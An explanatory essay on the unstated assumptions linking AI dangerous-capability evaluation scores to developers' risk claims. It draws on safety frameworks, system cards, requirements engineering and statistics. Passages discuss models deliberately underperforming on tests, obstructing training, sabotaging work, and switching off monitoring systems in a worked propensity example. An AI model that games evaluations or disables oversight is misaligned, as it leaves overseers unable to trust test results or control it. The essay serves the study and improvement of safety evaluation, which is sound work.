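# Hidden assumptions between AI risk claims and evaluation metrics, and how to trace them

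## From a test score to a statement about risk

Companies that train the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, mostly before release, and then publish conclusions about how much harm the models could do. The tests cover abilities such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and carrying out AI research without human help. The conclusions tend to be short statements, for example that the risk of a certain catastrophe is "very low", or that a model has not reached the level of ability at which the company would add safeguards.

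A risk claim is a statement about harm in the world, while a test score is a statement about how a model did on a set of exercises. To get from the score to the claim, someone has to decide who the attacker would be, which exercise can stand in for the attack, how many tries the model gets, and how high a score would be worrying. Developers write down some of these choices and leave others as unstated assumptions. A wrong assumption can persist for a long time without changing the score.

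Governments and companies act on evaluation results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by over 100 experts, found that highly consequential decisions about model releases rest partly on these evaluations. In 2025, for example, several companies added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release often fail to predict how models behave once people use them. It adds that there is no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk.

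### The links of the chain

The chain has seven links, from top to bottom: risk claim, threat model, capability or propensity, proxy task, metric, threshold, and decision. Developers work down the chain when they design tests, then argue back up from the score to the claim when they publish a conclusion.

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what route, with what resources and against which defences. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, contains two for chemical and biological weapons. In one, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, use a model to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. In the other, a well-funded team uses a model to design a novel weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. These threats need different tests because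 a model that explains textbook methods could help the first group a good deal without giving the well-funded team anything it lacked.

The developer uses the threat model to work out what a model would need to be able to do to cause harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes this step explicit. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, and defines each "critical capability level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause harm in that way. Often the capability is uplift, which is how much better a person performs with the model than with the best alternative. Someone has to choose that alternative. Google compares against a world without generative AI. For its novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic gives as an example a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model could show less uplift against the 2023 baseline, because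 that baseline already includes some help from AI.

A misuse path usually has several stages, and a test may cover only one. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities across models, splits the path into acquiring hazardous knowledge, getting past the model's defences, and producing content that someone could act on. Jin and colleagues measured all three in twelve commercial models in the chemical and biological domain. Models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted attempts to get past their defences, and when the best-defended models did comply, their content was no less usable. Jin and colleagues note that actual harm also depends on the user's intent, the deployment setting and any output filtering, which their scores do not include.

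Evaluators can't let a model attack a hospital to see whether it succeeds, so they use a proxy task, a safe or cheap substitute for the harmful activity. For hacking, a common proxy is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model tries to break into a deliberately vulnerable practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The test distribution is the range of tasks, prompts, tools and settings from which evaluators draw their cases. Elicitation is the effort to get the model's best performance, through better prompts, repeated attempts, more computation or further training. Poor elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, which means letting the model try several times and keeping the best result, though it thought the risk of having substantially underestimated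 its models was low.

The metric is the rule that turns the model's behaviour in the test into a number. "Share of tasks solved at the first attempt" and "share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts" are different metrics, but both are percentages and a headline may not distinguish them. The threshold is the value of the metric, or the described level of capability, at which the developer changes its conclusion or its safeguards. The decision that follows is whether to release the model, release it with more safeguards, hold it back, or stop training.

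Developers often define risk thresholds in words, and a test score alone can't show whether a model has met them. OpenAI rates models' cyber capability on a scale that includes the level "High", which it explains as the ability to develop working zero-day remote exploits (attacks through flaws that defenders don't yet know about) against well-defended systems, or to meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. That explanation includes no percentage, but the test results are percentages. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. Someone has to judge whether 76% on practice systems amounts to the ability OpenAI describes. At the time, OpenAI planned as though each new model could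 reach High. A few developers write the threshold as a score instead. Bengio and colleagues list xAI and Magic as companies that set thresholds on benchmarks, which are standardised tests. Such a threshold is easy to check, but the company still has to make a judgement earlier, when it picks the benchmark and the number.

Google uses both forms. It describes each critical capability level in words and sets an "alert threshold" below it, which may draw on test results and expert assessment. The alert is supposed to come while the model is still some margin below the level.

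In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe how developers usually assess the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and take some action if it can. They focus on the case where it can't, in which developers assume, mostly without writing it down, that the model is unlikely to have the dangerous capability and is therefore safe to deploy. Inferring this from a score below the threshold is a rule-out. Google's framework makes the inference part of its procedure, deeming the risk from a model acceptable if it has reached none of the framework's levels, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the harm. Whether the inference holds depends on several further facts about the tasks and the testing.

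### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do that could enable serious harm. A propensity evaluation measures how often a model does something harmful or forbidden that it is able to do. The distinction is easy to apply to people (most adults could shoplift but don't) and harder to apply to software, because evaluators observe only behaviour.

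*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The framework separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it. A model that refuses to write an exploit and a model that cannot write one both score zero on that item, but only the second model's score is evidence that it lacks the capability.

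Tendencies other than refusal can also change test results. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. A model that takes the $10 may be able to do this arithmetic but be averse to risk. The paper describes tests for four such tendencies, including risk aversion, which produced meaningful and predictable differences in performance between systems with similar capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that when researchers further trained language models to sound warm or empathetic, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

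The evidence a claim needs depends on its threat model. When a criminal uses the model as a tool, the criminal supplies the intention, so the main questions are what the model can do and how hard its safeguards are to get around. A model used inside a company might instead sabotage the company's work without any outsider intending it, so the model's own tendencies also matter. When this sabotage risk is hard to rule out, Anthropic expects a developer's argument to combine several things, including evidence that models can't carry out sabotage unnoticed and that they lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage.

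### Where the chain appears in public

No single document contains the whole chain. Its upper links and its thresholds are in safety frameworks, which developers publish in advance and revise from time to time. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that these have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Most of the frameworks use the mechanism described in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in which the developer compares evaluation results with capability thresholds to determine whether a model has crossed one.

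The scores are mostly in system cards (some companies write "model cards"), which are developers' public reports on a model's testing and safeguards at release. A risk report is a newer, periodic document that argues publicly about the total risk from a developer's models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains that each of the company's system cards analyses the capabilities of one model, while the risk report covers all of its models, adds the security controls and deployment safeguards, and gives an overall assessment of each threat.

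That report's summary table shows nearly the whole chain. Each column is a threat, and the rows run from the threat model through the relevant models, their capabilities and the safeguards to a final rating. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage by AI models and from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons low, "but with substantial uncertainty". The table has no column for cyberattacks by outsiders, although OpenAI and Google both set thresholds for them, so the claims a company makes depend on which threats it chose to include. The ratings are words without probabilities, which is normal in this field. Bengio and colleagues observe that safety frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power.

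A safety case is a fuller, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Google adds one to its assessment when a model has reached a critical capability level. For a model below every such level, Google relies on the rule-out alone.

In August 2026 two companies reported trouble with rule-outs within about a week of each other. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) concerns Astra, then an unreleased model. After a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" capability, the level above High. A Critical model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and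 extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. This fits OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment and a Critical one also needs them during development, regardless of release plans. The announcement defines the threshold but gives no test score, so an outside reader must take the lower half of the chain on trust.

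In February, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It was also less confident than before in its assessment of an internal model, because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A score that has stopped changing can't show whether a newer model is more dangerous than the last one, so Anthropic had to base its conclusion on other evidence.

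### Forty hacking tasks

Published cases are large and partly secret, so a small invented one is easier to follow. Suppose a developer claims that releasing its model will not noticeably raise successful break-ins at small organisations. To support this claim, the developer gives the model 40 hacking tasks and allows one attempt at each. The model solves 6, or 15%. This is well below the 50% threshold the developer had set, so the developer concludes "low risk" and releases the model.

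The arithmetic is right and nothing in this is absurd, but the developer has not written down a threat model or what an AI model would need to be able to do for break-ins to increase. A careful reader would have questions about the rest too.

About the metric:

- Why does only the first attempt count, and how many would a real attacker make?
- Does a task that the model nearly finished count the same as one it never started?
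- How much might the 15% change with another 40 tasks of the same kind?
- Is the score about the model working alone, or about a person working with it?

About the threshold:

- Where does 50% come from?
- If the model had solved 19 tasks, would the developer still have written "low risk"?
- What number of extra break-ins, if any, corresponds to a given score?

About the test distribution:

- Do the 40 tasks resemble the computers of a dental practice or a village school?
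- Do they include tricking an employee into giving up a password?
- Which tools did the model have, and what will users be able to connect to it after release?
- Did the model fail the other 34 tasks, or did it refuse some of them?
- Could it have recognised that it was in a test, and would it have acted differently if so?

Requirements traceability is the engineering practice of recording links, in both directions, between each high-level requirement and its designs and tests. Tracing the developer's claim this way would mean writing down every step between "low risk" and the 6 solved tasks, so that a reader could look for a step that is missing or does not fit.

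## What must be true for a score to support a risk claim

Software engineers had a version of this problem long before language models. A program can meet its specification and still fail the customer because its designers were wrong about something outside the computer. In *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out what else must be true for such a program to give the customer the intended result. With some adjustment, their account also applies to test scores and risk claims.

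### Requirements, specifications and the world

Zave and Jackson separate three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page summarises for students. A requirement, R, describes the world as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. A specification, S, describes something the engineers can build directly and that helps to bring R about. Domain knowledge, K, describes how the world is regardless of the machine. The specification is good enough when S and K together entail R:

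S, K ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that a reader can deduce the right side from the left. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that the deduction must need no further knowledge of the environment, so every fact about the world that the argument uses must be written in K.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The software can't observe anyone entering. It receives one signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. Jackson and Zave connect these signals and the lock to the requirement with two facts about the turnstile: each entry needs its own push, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Given these facts, the software will meet the requirement if it locks the barrier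 in time to prevent another push whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins. If visitors can climb over the barrier, entries can exceed payments even though the software still works as specified.

Such mistakes can be hard to spot because the rest of the reasoning is sound. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to set off. The software releases it when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. Air conditioning also makes the engine speed up, so on a hot day the brake could release when the driver wants to stay put. Van Lamsweerde suggests that a similar error may lie behind a serious incident involving an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw in the rain. The braking logic may have relied on the assumption that a plane's wheels turn if and only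 if it is moving along the runway, which is false when the plane aquaplanes.

### The same argument for a test score

For a risk claim, the test result T replaces the specification and the claim C replaces the requirement, so T and K together must entail C. In the invented hacking example, T is "the model solved 6 of 40 tasks at the first attempt" and C is "releasing the model will not noticeably raise successful break-ins at small organisations".

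T alone does not entail C, because T could be true and C false. For example, criminals might use the model mostly to write emails that trick employees into giving up their passwords. If those emails work, break-ins go up, even though the model still solved 6 of 40 tasks. Criminals might instead find the model useless and go back to their old tools. The score is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which will happen.

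The developer could close the gap by adding these statements to K:

- The model can raise break-ins only through abilities that the 40 tasks test.
- It does no better against the computers of small organisations than against the practice systems.
- Attackers can't get more out of the model than the developer did.
- A model that solves 15% of such tasks gives no noticeable help to people who already have other tools.

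Each of these is a load-bearing assumption, which means that if it is false, the developer no longer has grounds for the risk claim that break-ins will stay flat, even though they still might.

The statements in K also have to describe the environment as it will be once the system is running, because, as Jackson points out, introducing a new system almost always changes its surroundings. For a model, that is the world after release, when users have connected new tools to it and criminals have had time to learn what it is good for. An accurate statement about what attackers do today may therefore be the wrong one to rely on.

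The analogy with engineering is loose in one respect, because a claim that risk is "low" is about probability, whereas the turnstile argument is a strict deduction. Van Lamsweerde notes that arguments of this form get much more complicated when the requirement is to achieve something in a given percentage of cases, and that engineers have little support for handling them. A reviewer could find every step of an argument fairly convincing and still have serious doubts about the whole. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the four statements above. If the statements are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66%. If they are not, the chance could be anywhere from 60%, if no two are ever false together, to 90%, if all four are always false together.

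### Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart in effect try to write down K for AI evaluations in general. They list three assumptions for a model that already exists: the evaluators' threat models are comprehensive, the proxy tasks are valid, and their elicitation is adequate. These correspond to the first three statements in the hacking example. The fourth, about what a score of 15% means, is needed when a model solves some of the tasks and someone has to decide how many would be worrying.

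Comprehensive threat modelling means that the evaluators have considered every serious way the model could cause harm. To justify this, a developer must argue that the list of threats is complete, which is much harder than defending each item on it. Outside specialists can search for missing threats, but if they find none, the strength of that evidence depends on their skill. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, expect the problem to grow because AI systems learn from very different material than people do. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that human experts had missed.

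A proxy task is valid for ruling out a risk if a model that fails the task would also fail at the harmful activity. A developer could support this by showing that the proxy is a necessary step in the real attack, or an easier version of it. For hacking, it is not obvious that the proxy is easier. A test system with one carefully planted flaw may be easier to break into than a bank, but harder than a dental office that never changed its default password.

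The third assumption is that the evaluators elicited enough of the model's ability. In a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. Barnett and Thiergart recount that a later project called Naptime gave the same model different tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt. The model had not changed, so anyone who had ruled out the ability based on the 5% score would have been wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. Evaluators therefore can't show that they elicited enough just by following a standard procedure.

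The amount of elicitation needed depends on the threat. For misuse, evaluators need to be better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state. Evaluators can gain an advantage by testing versions of the model without safety training, or by training it further on the dangerous task, which outsiders normally can't do. They lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A claim about what attackers can do with a model may therefore assume that the company's computer security is good enough to prevent theft, which no capability test measures.

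If a model might cause harm on its own, evaluators need to do more than bring out its abilities better than human attackers could, because the model might use abilities that no evaluator brought out. It might also do badly on the test on purpose. *When can we trust model evaluations?* explains how the necessary assumption changes with the kind of test. If evaluators only prompt the model, they have to assume that it isn't gaming the test. Training the model on the task first makes deliberate failure harder to keep up, but evaluators then have to assume that the model can't obstruct the training. The essay considers this assumption fairly safe when the training uses worked examples of the same kind as the test questions. It considers the assumption weaker when the model learns by trial and error, because a model that never tries the dangerous action never receives a reward for it.

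Using a score to forecast risk requires more assumptions than using it to describe the model that was tested. Developers often test one model and then treat further training as safe until the next round of tests, and *Declare and Justify* lists seven additional assumptions behind this inference. Much of the reasoning depends on precursors, which are milder abilities that are supposed to appear before the dangerous ones. The alert thresholds in Google's framework depend on the same idea. Evaluators need a precursor they can measure, it has to appear before the dangerous ability, and the gap has to be long enough for a scheduled test to fall inside it. Any of these conditions can fail. One underlying improvement might produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together, or a better elicitation method might suddenly raise both. A developer could justify a forecast by showing that the precursor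 came first by a similar margin over several generations of models, though this evidence would not cover a breakthrough that changed the pattern.

### Halting when the assumptions are weak

Barnett and Thiergart argue that if regulation is to rely on evaluations, it should require developers to state and justify these assumptions. It should also require a halt to AI development when tests show unacceptable danger or the justifications are inadequate. They also think that many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified. Together, these views seem to imply that development should halt now, whatever the scores.

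One objection to this rule is that no model could pass it. Testing cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, since someone might later find a better way to bring it out. And if every model fails, a developer gains nothing under the rule by testing more carefully.

One answer is to use probabilistic predictions instead of strict guarantees, which a contributor to the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* considers unachievable. As the contributor describes it, evaluators would forecast a range for a model's capabilities and treat the model differently if the 95% upper bound crossed an agreed level. A model could pass such a test. But the range comes from past results and a statistical method, so it depends on further assumptions, including that future elicitation methods will resemble past ones, and the 95% does not account for the chance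 that those assumptions are false.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess the misuse risk of an existing model if they reliably outdid the attackers. So "nothing could pass" seems too strong for a claim about amateur criminals and a model whose weights are well protected. It is closer to the truth for claims about what a highly capable model would do of its own accord, for which they see no robust method even in theory. Much would depend on how strong a justification the regulator demanded. A regulator could also require developers to declare their assumptions without requiring them to halt, which would at least let outsiders see which assumptions a developer had trouble defending.

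### What a score measures

So far we have treated the 15% score as a plain fact about the model. Jo and Wilson argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025, in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026) that such a score is already an inference. Anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability relies on a theory of what capability means, usually an unwritten one.

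The usual theory comes from human testing. In classical test theory, an observed score is a true score plus an error. The errors average out to zero and have nothing to do with the test-taker's ability, so the evaluator can simply take the average over all the questions. Item response theory, which testing companies use for adaptive exams, instead estimates an underlying ability, θ, from which questions a test-taker gets right:

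probability of a correct answer = σ(aθ − b)

Here b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Jo and Wilson applied both theories to seven open-source language models on eight tasks. The model rankings were generally consistent, but a score could mean different things under the two theories. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but its estimated ability was lower on one of them because that task's questions were easier.

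Other theories treat capability as a set of separate skills. In one version, a test-taker can solve a problem only if it has every skill the problem requires. The choice of theory could change the conclusion about a dangerous capability. Suppose each hacking task needs four skills and the model has only three of them, so it scores close to zero. Under the averaging theory the model can do almost nothing, while under the skills theory it lacks one skill, which a human partner might be able to supply.

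Jo and Wilson also argue that language models break an assumption that all these theories share. People's errors are more or less random, but a model's performance shifts systematically with the wording of a question, the settings and the surrounding text. Adding questions reduces random error but not systematic error. If all 40 hacking tasks used the same unhelpful instructions, another 400 with those instructions would give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish a short card stating what a higher score should mean, which sources of variation they held fixed and, where feasible, whether the conclusion holds under a different theory.

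Jo and Wilson think a stated theory helps clarify what a score is predicting, but they agree that real-world performance is the final test. By that test, a score that reliably predicted break-ins would be useful whatever it measured. The case for a theory is stronger for catastrophic risks, because there are few or no past catastrophes to check the predictions against.

A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test things like personality that they couldn't observe directly. One way to check construct validity is to compare scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations (2026)* explains that scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and that the pattern should separate that ability from others. If a hacking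 benchmark ranked models exactly as a general-knowledge quiz does, it would be hard to say that the benchmark measured hacking.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, using 29 experts to code the papers' definitions, tasks, scoring and claims. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence for construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review left out tests that companies build and publish without formal peer review, so it doesn't measure the quality of dangerous-capability evaluations. It does suggest that when developers borrow an academic benchmark, often nobody has shown what it measures.

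External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test, and a test can have good construct validity without it. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score may be a fair measure of its skill at that kind of mathematics, but it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with. Similarly, the 40 hacking tasks might measure skill at finding software flaws very well and still be a poor guide to the dental practice, where an attacker would get in by using a password on a sticky note.

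### One attempt or ten

Even with good tasks, models with the same score can pose very different risks. For example, this could be true of two models that are both expected to score 15% on the 40 hacking tasks with one attempt at each.

Model A has a 15% chance of solving a given task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails the same task ten times in a row is 0.85^10, or about 20%. With ten attempts at each task, it would therefore solve about 80% of the 40 tasks, or 32.

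Model B always solves the same six tasks and never solves the others. With ten attempts, or a thousand, it still solves 15%.

If p is the chance of solving a task in one attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The expected score is the average of this chance over all the tasks. For a one-attempt score of 15%, the ten-attempt score is highest when every task has the same p and lowest when every p is either 0 or 1. A model with an even chance on 12 of 40 tasks and no chance on the other 28 falls in between. Its expected one-attempt score is also 15%, and its expected ten-attempt score is almost exactly 30%, or 12 tasks.

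The developer's threshold was 50%. Model A easily exceeds it when given ten attempts and Model B never does, so "low risk" could be right for Model B and wrong for Model A. The ten-attempt figure better fits an attacker who can easily try again and can tell when an attempt has worked, while the one-attempt figure better fits someone whose first failure sets off an alarm. Choosing a metric therefore means making an assumption about the attacker's situation.

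Just one more run would distinguish the two models. Model A would solve, on average, about five of the 34 tasks it failed the first time, with only a 0.4% chance of solving none, whereas Model B would certainly solve none.

The score is also subject to sampling error. If the 40 tasks are a random sample from a larger set, 6 successes are consistent with a true one-attempt success rate of about 6% to 30%, at the 95% confidence level. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

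### No failures in 300 trials

In a propensity evaluation, the reassuring result is usually that the model never did the forbidden thing. Suppose a developer puts a model into 300 situations in which it could switch off a monitoring system, and it never does. If the true rate of this behaviour is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^300. This chance is 5% when p is 0.99% and lower for any higher p, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is just under 1%. When a test finds no cases, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this bound.

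A rate of 1% over a million uses is 10,000 events. The true number could be zero, but the test can't rule out 10,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm, since 10,000 rude replies would be a nuisance but 10,000 disabled monitors might be a disaster. To bring the upper bound down to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million independent trials with no cases.

Trials are often less independent than they look. If the 300 trials are 30 situations that the developer ran ten times each, and the model always does the same thing in the same situation, there are only 30 independent observations. The upper bound rises to about 9.5%, or 95,000 events in a million uses.

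All of these figures assume that the test cases come from the same distribution as real uses. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a cybersecurity exam. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from that set. Suppose that 10% of real uses are of a kind that the 300 trials left out, such as sessions that run for several days, and that the model switches off its monitor in 30% of those and never otherwise. The developer would record no events even in 3 million more trials of the original kind, but the rate across real uses would be 3%, or 30,000 events in a million uses, which is three times the supposed upper bound.

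More trials reduce sampling error, but to deal with missing cases the developer has to know something about real use, and that knowledge belongs in K. Few benchmark builders sample in a way that would help. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling from a defined set of possible tasks, even for part of the benchmark. Random sampling of ordinary use would not be enough to assess misuse, because attackers look for the inputs that work. If one prompt in 100,000 gets past a model's defences, a random test of 300 prompts will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it.

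## What published evaluation reports state and leave out

Outsiders can challenge the statements in K only if they know what those statements are. Several groups of researchers have therefore compared developers' documents with checklists to see which details they include and omit.

### Three system cards and one standard

The most detailed reading of these reports covers chemical and biological weapons evaluations. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three system cards with the reporting standard STREAM. The cards, released between April and June 2025, were OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

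*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what an outside expert would need to know to interpret a benchmark result in this area. It grew out of a checklist that Righetti wrote in 2024, and according to GovAI's summary of STREAM, its authors consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped write the standard, so their comparison doesn't test whether it lists the right information.

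STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which ask a developer for:

- the threat and capability that the test is about, the results that would rule the capability in or out, and an example question with an answer
- the number and type of questions, and how people or software graded the answers
- the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, and the elicitation methods
- average or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions
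- the scores of human experts and how the testers recruited them, or some other comparison with an explanation
- the overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, and any notable disagreement about it

Some criteria are alternatives. For example, a developer describes either its human graders or its automatic grader. Counting only one side of each alternative leaves 23 criteria.

A report earns partial credit on a STREAM criterion if it includes every detail on a minimum list, and full credit if it also includes most or all of a longer list. Two of the three researchers scored most of the tests separately and noted the passages they relied on, but only one made the first pass through the Gemini card. All three then discussed every score and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Before finalising the scores, they sent them with their reasons to each company's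 safety team and considered any objections, so a developer could point out a passage they had missed.

Reed and colleagues found that 16 of the 23 criteria earned at least partial credit on at least one test in the three cards. Eight of those 16 earned full credit on at least one test, and the remaining 7 of the 23 earned no credit. These totals overstate how much any one card reports, because they combine the best results from all three. On any single test, the Claude 4 card earned credit for at most 11 of 23 criteria and the Gemini card for at most 5 of 19. The o3 card earned credit for 11 of 20 on a test about laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions about biological risk.

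The reports often omitted different information. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests whether models can find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Google gave confidence intervals for its result but no human score for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human score but no confidence intervals. OpenAI also used an easier answer format than the test's makers later recommended.

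The missing human score matters for the conclusion. Google's card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six multiple-choice tests, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three, though the virology comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, who took a harder version. Google had concluded that the model did not yet "consistently or completely" help with the key bottleneck stages of making a weapon. That could still be right, since someone can do well on multiple-choice questions and be little help in a laboratory. But the conclusion then depends on a difference between doing well on these tests and giving practical help, which readers have no reason to consider when they see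 only scores for Gemini models.

The seven criteria that no card met included an example question, full elicitation details, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without an example question, it is hard to judge whether a proxy task is valid. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons, including steps in turning an agent into a weapon. A reader can't tell from this whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. Without the elicitation details, nobody outside the company can judge whether its testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

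The third omission makes it hard to tell whether the score affected the conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI's framework mentions "indicative thresholds" that the company uses internally, but neither company explained what combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh evidence as a whole instead of following a fixed rule. They suggest that a developer could still publish, before testing, a set of results that would indicate a substantially higher risk, and remain free to revise it.

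The comparison covers three cards, one area of risk and one kind of test. It leaves out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and trials with people. Reed and colleagues chose companies with relatively detailed reports, because some others had published nothing, or too little to score, about their flagship models. So the industry as a whole was probably less open than these results suggest.

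### How often developers state their assumptions

STREAM covers particular details of a test, whereas Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, graded assumptions as a separate item. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside evaluators, on nine items. Each item scored 0 if the report left it out, 1 for minimal coverage and 2 for comprehensive coverage. Eighteen reports acknowledged limitations, eight of them comprehensively. Only 12 stated any assumptions, and none did so comprehensively.

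Staufer and colleagues also reviewed 25 earlier works on evaluation and auditing, and 23 of them made stating assumptions a central recommendation, more than did so for any of the other eight items. Reports may leave out assumptions more often than limitations because limitations are easier to write. A limitation such as "our tests may not cover every case" is true of any evaluation, while an assumption such as "attackers can't get more out of the model than we did" could be shown to be false.

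Only seven of the 20 reports specified what access, computing power or time the evaluators had. None stated what would make its results out of date, such as further training or a new use of the model, so a reader would not know when to stop relying on them.

Safety frameworks have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

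One criterion grades whether a company states what must be true for its safety measures to work, but it covers only measures against losing control of a model. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less, the grade for frameworks that barely mention a topic or leave it out. Google scored highest, at 50%, for acknowledging that such measures rest on assumptions about things like a model's propensities, but it did not list the assumptions behind any particular measure. On another criterion, for numerical capability thresholds, eight companies scored 10% or less, often because they used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much uplift is meaningful.

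The overall percentages depend on a demanding benchmark and on the researchers' weights, so the scores on individual criteria are more informative. SaferAI, which produced the study, had also contributed to G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues scored an earlier version of Anthropic's policy than the one it adopted in February 2026.

### Strong scores without an explanation

A developer could fill in most of a checklist and still not explain its conclusion. Stein-Perlman (2025) argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies often reported strong results and then concluded that the model was safe without explaining how that conclusion followed from the results.

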